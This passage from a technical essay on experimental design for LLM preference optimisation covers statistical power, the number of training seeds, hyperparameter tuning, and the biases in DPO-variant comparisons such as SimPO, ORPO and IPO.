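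The reported scores also do not match the description of the test. Each test set has 150 problems, and the untrained DeepSeek-R1 model answered each problem once with greedy decoding. Its reported DeepMath score is 64.2%, but 96 correct answers would give 64.0% and 97 would give 64.7%, so the scoring or the test set must differ from the description. Three runs are enough for the narrow claim if the printed means and standard deviations are right, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the raw scores.

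In a similar example from pretraining, *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) compared a new model design with three alternatives, using three seeds for each. The new design lowered validation loss by only 0.0153 compared with one of the alternatives, but this was about 5.5 times the typical spread between runs, and a one-sided Welch's test gave p = 0.0017. The size of a gap relative to the spread between runs matters more than its size on the benchmark's own scale.

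### A spread of 4.4 points

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The runs used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, not preference optimisation. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

The largest effect of any change in data or training recipe was 6.3 points, and another was 3.2. For 90% power, the formula gives

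$$n = 21.0 \times \left(\frac{4.4}{6.3}\right)^2 \approx 11 \qquad \text{and} \qquad n = 21.0 \times \left(\frac{4.4}{3.2}\right)^2 \approx 40$$

runs per method. For 80% power it gives 8 and 30. The team could not afford even the smaller number at 90% power, and dropped five conclusions that it had already written down.

These numbers are very uncertain because the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take only 3 runs per method at the lower end and more than 400 at the upper end. The three scores support the paper's warning about differences between single runs, but they provide little evidence on whether 11 runs would be enough.

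The scores may also not be normally distributed. Two runs were almost equal and one was about eight points lower, so the paper suggests that training may occasionally fail instead of varying smoothly. If one run in three fails, a team that trains three models will see no failure 30% of the time. The team might then find a standard deviation of a few tenths of a point and conclude that a single run is enough. When failures are possible, researchers need enough runs to estimate the failure rate, which they should report along with the mean.

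One accuracy effect did survive, a difference of 6.9 points between training recipes (permutation p = 0.0008). The team found it by comparing recipes across 15 separately trained models instead of repeating one configuration. Models trained for different experiments can thus serve as replicates if researchers group them by the choice under study and their other differences do not favour one group.

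### The power of five seeds in the oxRL sweep

Li states that five seeds per method give the oxRL sweep 80% power to detect effects of at least 1.0 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. Neither figure is correct. With five runs per method, the power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is about 20% at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about 2% after the Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons. Reaching 80% would take 26 runs per method, even without the correction.

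The two figures in the claim also do not match each other. A difference of 1.0 point equals 0.8 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points. DPO's printed value is 2.27, and only two of the 20 methods, ORPO and IPO, have a value below 1.25. With DPO's value for both methods, a one-point difference needs

$$n = 15.7 \times \left(\frac{2.27}{1.0}\right)^2 \approx 81$$

runs per method, or about 153 with the Bonferroni correction. The next table shows what the five-seed design can detect under the same assumption.

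| Five runs per method, σ = 2.27 | 5% threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Power for a true difference of 1 point | 9% | below 1% |
| Observed gap needed for significance | 3.3 points | 6.2 points |
| True difference detected with 80% power | 4.6 points | 7.7 points |

The second row also shows why significant results from small experiments tend to overstate the real difference. If a variant is truly one point better than DPO, it can reach significance only when chance makes the gap look about three times as large. A paper that reports only its significant gains will therefore overstate them.

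Li argues that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the conclusion, since none of the 20 was a significant winner even though the top-ranked variant had an effect size above 2. But a large effect size with a non-significant result is a sign of low power. If ORPO's true lead were the 2.48 standard deviations observed, a comparison with five runs per method would have passed the corrected threshold less than half the time.

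The statement that no variant beats DPO therefore means only that none had a lead large enough to pass a strict test with five runs. This is a fair reason to keep DPO as the default for now, but it doesn't rule out gains above Li's estimate of about one point. Even for the hinge loss, whose mean was only 0.1 points above DPO's, the uncorrected 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to +3.5 points.

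Showing that two methods are practically equal requires a different test. Researchers choose a margin, such as one point, and test whether the true difference is smaller than that in either direction. With a one-point margin and σ of 2.27, this takes about 90 runs per method for 80% power if the methods are exactly equal. Five runs were plenty to detect SimPO's deficit of 11.5 points because it was so large.

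### Planning from a small pilot

Researchers usually estimate the σ in the formula from a few pilot runs. Because the formula squares σ, an estimate that is half the true value leads to a plan with only a quarter of the runs required.

To detect a one-point difference, a team that used Li's three-run standard deviation for DPO, corrected to 0.75, would plan for 9 runs per method by the simple formula. If it used the 2.27 from Li's five-seed sweep, it would plan for 81. The printed three-run value of 0.61, which was calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1, would lead it to plan for only 6.

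Colas and colleagues show how a five-run pilot can lead to a final experiment with too few runs. In their example, the true standard deviation is 1 and the difference to detect is 0.9, which takes 17 runs per method in a one-sided test. If the pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 0.4, which they consider quite possible, the calculation gives only 7 runs, and the true power is a little below 50%. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final experiment larger than the calculation suggests.

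The next table shows how much the size of the pilot matters. The second column gives the planned number of runs as a share of the number needed, set so that one pilot in ten would lead a team to plan a smaller share. The third column gives the factor by which to multiply the planned number so that it is large enough in 80% of cases, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Pilot runs | Planned share of the runs needed, unluckiest tenth | Safety factor |
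|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% or less | 4.5 |
| 5 | 27% or less | 2.4 |
| 10 | 46% or less | 1.7 |
| 20 | 61% or less | 1.4 |

A pilot of 20 runs can be larger than the experiment it is meant to plan. Pooling the variances of several methods reduces the number of runs needed per method, if their spreads are similar. For example, three runs each of five methods give ten degrees of freedom, compared with nine from ten runs of one method. But spreads may differ between methods, as IPO's small spread in Li's experiments suggests.

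Borrowing a standard deviation from another study is also risky. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, detecting the same difference in one fairness measure took five seeds for models trained on 460 hours of speech and one seed for models trained on 960 hours. The paper recommends estimating the spread for each training set-up. Because its own estimates of spread come from six runs, it describes its seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude. For a different measure, the formula gave 94 seeds, which the paper takes to mean more than anyone will train.

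A pilot can also mislead a team about the difference itself. Colas and colleagues used the gap observed in their pilot as the difference to detect, but a small pilot can overestimate the gap, especially if the team continues only with promising methods. A safer choice is the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this for paired comparisons, together with a pilot of about 10 seeds to estimate the standard deviation s_D of the per-seed differences. The number of shared seeds is then approximately

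$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,s_D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

To detect a difference of one standard deviation of a single method's scores, an unpaired t-test needs 17 runs per method. Pairing runs by seed reduces this to 10 if the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but increases it to 18 if they are uncorrelated.

A team should fix the number of runs before looking at the results. If it adds seeds until the p-value drops below 0.05, each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck, so the false positive rate rises above 5%.

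### More runs or more prompts

Whether to spend a budget on more runs or more prompts depends on which contributes more uncertainty. CU-DPO varies little between runs, but each of its test sets has only 150 problems, so its 4.5-point gain on DeepMath is about seven problems. If CU-DPO and its baseline gave different results on 15% of the problems, the choice of problems alone would contribute a standard error of about 3 points. The gain appears on all three test sets, which strengthens the evidence, but more seeds would not reduce this error.

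An invented example shows how the numbers of runs and prompts together affect the difference a comparison can detect. Retraining has a standard deviation of 1 point, repeated answers to a prompt have a variance of 0.125 as in the earlier examples, and the tendency of a prompt to suit one method has a variance of 0.04 for each method. The table gives the smallest true difference detectable with 80% power, using the simple formula and treating all the variances as known.

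| Runs per method | 805 prompts | 3,220 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |

The minimum would be 4.0 points with one run per method and unlimited prompts, and 2.8 points with unlimited runs and 805 prompts. In this example, training three models and testing them on four times as many prompts is better than training ten and keeping the original prompts. Extra prompts also take less compute, because they require new answers and judgments but no training. But if a claim concerns only the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval 2, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and more runs can reduce the minimum to zero.

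*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) makes a similar calculation for models that play games against a shared set of opponents. It separates the variance of the gap between models across opponents from the variance across repeated games with the same opponent. Playing more games reduces only the second part, so the number of opponents limits what the comparison can detect. The study uses seeds for repeated games, not for repeated training runs.

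Enlarging a very small test set should come before adding training runs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on a few GPUs, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500. Addressing that problem with more training runs would have taken a lot of compute.

Some researchers set a minimum detectable effect that accounts for both the choice of problems and the variance between runs. The intervals in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cover only the choice of problems. After adding the variance between two control runs, the paper puts its minimum detectable effect near 0.03 and bases no claim on a smaller difference. This is more careful than using the intervals alone, but two runs give such an uncertain estimate of the variance that the true minimum could be much higher.

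### The cost of replication

Li reports training times on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. A DPO run took about 20 minutes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 6 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. SimPO took 14 minutes and 5.5 hours. The table gives the training time and cost of comparing the two methods, using Li's estimate of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Runs per method | 1.5B, full fine-tuning | 7B, LoRA |
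|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 hours, $5 | 35 hours, $104 |
| 5 | 2.8 hours, $9 | 58 hours, $173 |
| 10 | 5.7 hours, $17 | 115 hours, $345 |
| 20 | 11 hours, $34 | 230 hours, $690 |
| 81 | 46 hours, $138 | 932 hours, $2,795 |

Evaluation adds 5 to 30 minutes per model. Larger preference datasets, full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model and a paid judge would all raise the cost. But many research groups can afford ten runs per method at this scale, and for small models cost is hardly a reason to do only three.

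The cost rises quickly when a study compares many methods. Li's sweep of 20 methods used 100 runs and took about 30 GPU-hours of training. Running each method 81 times would have taken 1,620 runs and roughly 490 GPU-hours of training, plus about 420 for evaluation at Li's average rate. That would have cost about $2,700 in total, almost four times as much as Li's whole study, which used about 235 GPU-hours for some 240 runs.

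The original sweep would have given more precise comparisons from the same 100 runs if DPO had received more of them. All 19 comparisons depend on DPO's mean, so an extra DPO run helps more than an extra run of any one alternative. With 24 runs for DPO and 4 for each alternative, the standard error of each comparison would be about 15% smaller, assuming all the methods had the same spread.

For larger models, one compromise is to repeat runs only in a cheaper setting. Repeating every model at every size would have cost too much, so *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* retrained the four designs with three seeds at one small size and used single runs elsewhere. This confirms the gap at the small size, but the spread may be different for larger models. Li's 7-billion-parameter runs can't be used to estimate the spread for DPO, because Li did not repeat them after fixing the data sampler.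 Ten DPO runs at that size would take about 60 GPU-hours, or $180, and would give a first usable estimate.

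## What repeated seeds cannot show about an improvement

If a paper reports a stable gain across five training seeds per method, the result shows stability at only one choice of settings. A different learning rate, SFT checkpoint or model size could still remove or reverse the gain, so how far the result can be generalised depends on what the researchers varied besides the seed.

### Four claims and the designs they need

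"Stable improvement" can refer to at least four claims. Each claim in the table includes more sources of variation than the one above it. The last column gives the number of training runs needed to compare two methods in a hypothetical plan.

| Method A beats method B… | What varies | Design | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| at these settings | Training seed | Several runs of each method from one checkpoint on the same pairs | 10 |
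| when both are well tuned | Also the learning rate, β and γ | An equal search for both methods, then new runs at the chosen settings | 58 |
| from other starting points of the same kind | Also the SFT checkpoint and preference pairs | The tuned comparison, repeated for several checkpoints and sets of pairs | 174 |
| on other models and tasks | Also model size, model family and benchmark | The same again for each model, with separate results for each | 522 |

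The plan uses five runs per method at fixed settings. The search adds 24 settings per method with one run each, so two methods need 2 × (24 + 5) = 58 runs. Using three starting checkpoints, each with its own preference pairs, triples that to 174, and using three model sizes triples it again to 522. Extra benchmarks need more evaluation but no more training.

Running more seeds does not measure variation from sources that the experiment holds fixed. Even when the SFT checkpoint is varied, five runs from each of three checkpoints give only three independent observations of how the starting point affects the result.

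### Comparisons in which every method is tuned

The most detailed evidence on tuning comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who compared eight methods at their best settings. The table shows length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The number of settings follows from the ranges the paper lists.

| Method | Type of loss | Settings tried, 8B | Best score, 3B | Best score, 8B | Mean of the three best settings, 8B |
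|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 |

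The team concludes that, after tuning, all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. IPO, SimPO and ORPO score 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than DPO on the larger model, but each score comes from a single run. By the 2.77σ rule, even the largest lead would exceed ordinary variation only if the standard deviation across runs were below about 0.5 points. ORPO's first place also depends on one setting. Its second- and third-best settings average 24.4, almost four points below its best, so its mean over the three best settings is lower than DPO's. The high score could come from a narrow optimum or a lucky run, and a few more seeds at that setting would help to tell which.

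The larger difference is between the two types of loss. A *pairwise* loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, while a *pointwise* loss raises the first reward and lowers the second separately. The methods also differ in the score they use as a reward. ORPO and ASFT replace DPO's implicit reward with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's length-normalised probability. On the 8B model, ORPO, which is pairwise, is 7.4 points ahead of ASFT, which is pointwise. DPO is also pairwise but uses a different score from ORPO, and the two are 1.4 points apart.

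On the 8B model, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one. There are 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, so a permutation test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest it can produce. The test doesn't need repeated seeds, because each method counts as one observation and the spread within each group includes variation between runs. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because the pointwise methods were tuned over 24 to 36 settings each and the pairwise ones over 7 to 24.

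The grouping is somewhat debatable, since Cal-DPO's loss has both a pairwise and a pointwise part. But the same division appeared on Mistral 7B, which makes coincidence less likely. On the 3B model, the average gap was only 0.5 points (p = 0.057).

Tuning one setting can change a score by more than the gains reported for most new methods. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which is equivalent to β = 1. Adding β and tuning it on the 8B model raised ORPO's LC win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On a summarisation task with the 3B model, ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 points. Running more seeds at β = 1 would only have given a more precise estimate of how ASFT performs at a poor setting.

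Even a large search may miss the best settings if the best value it finds is at the edge of the range tested, because a value outside that range may be better. For DPO and IPO on the 8B model, the best learning rate was the highest one tested. In a separate experiment on mathematics with Qwen models, SimPO worked best with β = 20, also the highest value tested.

### The best setting and a typical setting

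In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined how much methods depend on their settings. They criticised papers that tune a new method and compare it with a baseline at default settings. They compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each answer's reward by its length. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset and tested it on prompts from another, with a reward model as judge. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

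At their best settings, the three methods had similar average rewards. In direct comparisons, DPO's answers won 47.5% of the time against SimPO's and lost 51.1%. The methods differed more at less successful settings. At each method's 75th-percentile setting, DPO won only 44.3% of the time. Many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model.

The better method can therefore depend on how much tuning a user can do. Suppose method A scores 30 at one setting in ten and 20 at the others, while method B scores 28 at half of its settings and 24 at the rest. After a full search, A's best score is two points higher than B's. A user who tries three settings at random will find A's good setting only 27% of the time, so the expected best score is 22.7 for A and 27.5 for B.

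This kind of comparison also depends on which settings the researchers include. Adding more unsuitable values of β would lower DPO's average without changing the method. Ahrabian and colleagues extended their ranges until scores levelled off or became extremely variable. That rule is reasonable, but another team could choose different limits.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran an even larger search, with more than 3,500 training runs of seventeen methods. They tried three values for each of three settings, which gives 27 combinations per method. They tested these on two tasks, one of them with two kinds of reward, which accounts for about 1,400 runs. The paper does not explain the rest, but its list of best learning rates includes a value that is not in the search it describes, so the actual search was probably wider. It mentions no repeated seeds.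 The study leaves out SimPO, and its DPO is an online version that collects new preferences during training.

The paper's power calculation covers only the number of test prompts. The team compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, a number they describe as enough for 80% power. With 200 clear wins or losses, a comparison has 80% power to distinguish a win rate of about 60% from 50%. But the judge was accurate only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 54%, and the true rate would have to be 75% to appear as 60%.

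The calculation also covers only comparisons with the SFT model. On the summarisation task, GRPO had a win rate of 75% and DPO 69%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of this 6-point gap would be 4.5 points, so 200 prompts are too few to rank the two methods, even ignoring variation between training runs. The study gives clearer evidence that results depend on the task. DPO and IPO both had win rates of 69% on summarisation, but on a dialogue task DPO stayed at 69% while IPO had only 51%.

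### What happens when researchers report the best run

Trying several seeds or settings produces several scores, and picking the highest biases the reported result upwards. On average, the highest of n normally distributed scores from one method exceeds the method's long-run mean by the following amounts.

| Runs to choose from | Standard deviations above the mean | Points, if σ = 0.5 | Points, if σ = 2 |
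|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

If a team reports the best of five runs for its own method but a single run for an equally good baseline, its method will appear 1.16 standard deviations better on average. Reporting the best of five for both removes this advantage only if their spreads are equal, because a more variable method gains more from selection. In Li's corrected runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, IPO had a higher mean than KTO (52.2 compared with 51.2). But KTO varied more, and a table of best runs would have ranked it above IPO (53.2 compared with 52.5).

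The effect has been known since at least 2020. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four datasets, changing only the random seeds. The best runs scored substantially higher than previously published BERT results.

A team that wants to release one good model can sensibly choose the best of several runs, but it is misleading to present that model's score as the method's expected result.

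Unequal tuning has the same effect as unequal numbers of seeds. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only five values of β for DPO, since DPO has no margin γ. If none of these settings made a difference, the best of 24 runs would still exceed the best of five by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. A method with more hyperparameters needs a larger search, but a larger search is also more likely to produce a high score by chance.

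The problem is harder to notice when a new method contains an older one as a special case. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) combines parts of several DPO variants. One part mixes SimPO's constant margin, γ, with the reference model in proportions set by α. Setting α = 0 gives SimPO, and α = 1 gives DPO with length normalisation. *RainbowPO* first tuned γ with α = 0, then kept that γ and tuned α. It reports that a value of α between 0 and 1 worked better than either 0 or 1.

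Because the search includes α = 0, its best result can never be lower than the SimPO result from the same search. If α had no effect and the team compared one SimPO run with one run at each of four other values of α, at least one of the four would beat SimPO 80% of the time. The probability would be lower if the SimPO run was already the best of several, as it may have been after tuning γ. The mixture may well be a real improvement, but confirming it would take new runs at the chosen α and at α = 0.

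Choosing among checkpoints raises the same issue because scores fluctuate during training. A team that evaluates ten checkpoints on the benchmark and reports the highest score benefits from selection, though less than it would with ten independent runs, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Lin and colleagues avoided this in CaveBench by choosing checkpoints on separate validation episodes. Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT checkpoint on the test set. All three methods started from that checkpoint, so the choice does not obviously favour any of them, but it may slightly inflate all the scores.

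Methods should also have comparable amounts of training. Li's main table marks the 1.5B results for two online methods, GSPO and CISPO, as coming from checkpoints after one epoch, although the shared configuration specifies three. Li compares both with SGRPO, whose result has no such mark, and attributes an 18-point gap between SGRPO and GSPO to the loss function, but some of that gap could come from GSPO's shorter training.

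A team can avoid most of these biases by using validation data to choose settings and checkpoints, then training new runs with seeds that were not used in making the choice. The selection does not bias the mean of the new runs.

### A significant result at an unsuitable setting

In the oxRL sweep, SimPO scored below DPO, and this was the only difference from DPO to pass the corrected threshold. The result is statistically sound but can mislead, because Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 and tuned neither. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but the usual values of β for SimPO are 2.0 to 2.5. Ahrabian and colleagues searched from 1.0 to 2.5, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best result on the 8B model at 1.0.

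A β of 0.1 is common for DPO but has a different effect in SimPO, because DPO multiplies β by a sum over all the tokens in an answer and SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, β = 0.1 on the sum has the same effect as β = 10 on the average. The scale differs in the same way for LN-DPO, for which Ahrabian and colleagues searched β from 1.0 to 3.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.5 for ordinary DPO.

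Let Δ be the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. SimPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ − γ), and the strength with which training increases Δ is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

The preferred answer reaches the target margin when Δ = γ/β. Li's settings require a difference of 5 per token, so a typical token of the preferred answer would have to be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a difference of 0.5, or a factor of 1.6, is enough.

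The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels the small constant β in front of the formula because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. The factor σ(γ − βΔ) matters more because it determines how much weight each pair receives.

| Δ per token | Weight with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | Weight with β = 2, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
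| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

With the usual settings, training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and nearly ignores those it ranks correctly by a large margin. With Li's settings, all pairs have almost the same weight, so training continues to separate answers that the model already ranks correctly. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the model moves, so this continued training could damage the model's ability to generate good solutions.

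Li's training curves for the smallest model are consistent with this account. SimPO's training loss stayed higher and noisier than DPO's, and its validation loss hardly changed. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, SimPO's loss falls only from 0.97 to 0.91 as Δ rises from 0 to 1, so even a large change in the model would barely lower it. But Li did not train SimPO with a larger β, so the sweep cannot show how much of the deficit comes from this setting.

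The five seeds and the very small p-value support the claim that SimPO with β = 0.1 performs worse than DPO on this model and data. More seeds would make that claim more certain but would provide no evidence about SimPO with β = 2. Tuning could change the result considerably, since SimPO trails by 11.5 points and ASFT gained 8.3 points from tuning β alone.

### Results from other starting checkpoints

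The starting checkpoint can also change which method performs better. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT checkpoints on seven different amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of the UltraChat dataset, and applied all eight methods to each. The pairwise methods were generally ahead when the checkpoint had been trained on more than 5% of the data. At 3%, the pointwise method ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest method after SFT on the full dataset. The team reused the settings that had worked best with the full SFT data, so the change in order could reflect unsuitable settings as well as the checkpoint. They ran each method only once per checkpoint, so it could also be partly chance.

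The same team found a much larger effect when they changed ORPO's starting point. As designed, ORPO combines SFT and preference optimisation in one stage, starting from a base model. Trained this way on UltraFeedback, it had an LC win rate of 14.8. When the team did SFT first and then used only the preference part of ORPO's loss, the win rate was 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. Repeating the original procedure with more seeds could have confirmed that it was almost nine points behind DPO, but not that the missing SFT stage accounted for the gap.

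Two studies that tuned the settings of both DPO and IPO also disagree about which method is better. Zhao and colleagues started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and found that DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from their own SFT checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B and found IPO ahead by 1.4 points. The preference pairs and search ranges may also have differed, so the disagreement has several possible causes, including variation between runs.

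### SimPO's reversal at seven billion parameters

Li reports that SimPO rises from last among the offline methods to first at 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, using the corrected runs for the 1.5B and 3B models. The last column uses a more tolerant rule for finding the answer in the model's text.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
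| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

If the result holds, a ranking from small models gives little guidance for larger ones, and no number of seeds at 1.5 billion parameters could have revealed this. Li recommends SimPO for models of at least 7 billion parameters trained with LoRA, though the evidence is thin. Li trained SFT, DPO and SimPO with two seeds each at this size, but only before fixing the data sampler, so each method effectively has one run.

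SimPO's lead over DPO is 2.0 points, or 26 of the 1,319 problems. By the 2.77σ rule, this gap would exceed ordinary variation only if the standard deviation across runs were below 0.7 points. In the corrected 1.5B runs, the standard deviation was 0.75 points for DPO and 2.18 for SimPO. Larger models may vary less, but nobody has measured this here. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT would exceed ordinary variation with a standard deviation of up to 3.4 points.

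The scoring rule has an even larger effect. Under tolerant scoring, SimPO comes fourth of the five methods, four points behind DPO and less than one point ahead of SFT. Li attributes the reversal partly to SimPO's answers at this size following the expected format unusually well. That may be useful to someone who needs answers in exactly this format, but it is weak evidence that SimPO teaches a 7-billion-parameter model more mathematics. A strict score above the tolerant one is also unusual, possibly because the model often writes more numbers after its answer, which a tolerant rule could mistake for the answer.

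Only the 7B results come from LoRA, so the columns differ in training method as well as model size. To separate the two effects, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA and got results similar to those from full fine-tuning. But strict scoring makes the 3B results a poor measure of mathematical ability. The LoRA scores for SFT (18.04%) and SimPO (6.90%) are also identical to those from the original full fine-tuning runs. These matches could be coincidences, but they could also mean that the LoRA setting had no effect or that the evaluation loaded the wrong checkpoints. The most direct test would be to fully fine-tune the 7B model, which Li did not do.

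Li used the same β and γ for SimPO at every model size, although the best values can change with the model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for DPO was 0.01 on the 3B model and 0.003 on the 8B model with the same data. SimPO could therefore have risen in the ranking because β = 0.1 is less harmful for a larger model or with LoRA, even if a well-tuned SimPO would have ranked the same at both sizes.

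The same models can also rank differently on different benchmarks. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was 10.4 points behind DPO on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, but 0.2 points ahead on MATH, which has harder problems. The five methods Li tested on MATH all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, and each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of problems. SimPO's second place on MATH is therefore no evidence of an advantage. The result mainly suggests that differences on the trained task may not carry over to others.

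A method's advantage could plausibly depend on model size. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use part of a model's capacity to adjust the level of rewards for each prompt. Pairwise losses don't require this, because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged. The team tested the idea on artificial data with very small networks, averaging 1,000 seeds per configuration. When reward levels differed between prompts, pairwise losses had the clearest advantage in networks with three hidden units. The advantage disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units, which had enough capacity to learn both the levels and the differences. The experiment shows that such an effect can occur, but measurements on the real language models gave the explanation clear support only at 8 billion parameters.

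### Why replication at fixed settings is still needed

Repeated seeds can still show the effect of the loss at particular settings, provided researchers change only the loss and keep the model, data and settings the same. Any difference beyond run-to-run variation must then come from the loss. A comparison of tuned methods cannot isolate the loss, because the settings can differ too. On the 8B model, for example, Gorbatovski and colleagues compare DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with ORPO at half that rate. Their result is more useful to someone choosing a method, but it combines the effects of the loss and the learning rate.

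Replication at fixed settings also takes the least compute of the four designs, and the wider ones depend on it. Without an estimate of the spread between runs, a team cannot tell whether one value of β is better than another or just had a luckier run. If a gain disappears when the team repeats the original experiment with new seeds, there is little reason to test it on other models with hundreds more runs.

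A study that tunes its methods needs to repeat only the best setting of each. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, and each training run took three to six hours on eight GPUs, or one to two GPU-days. Five new runs of the best setting for all eight methods at one model size would have added 40 to 80 GPU-days, or 6% to 12% of the total. They would have shown whether ORPO's 28.25 was typical for its best setting.
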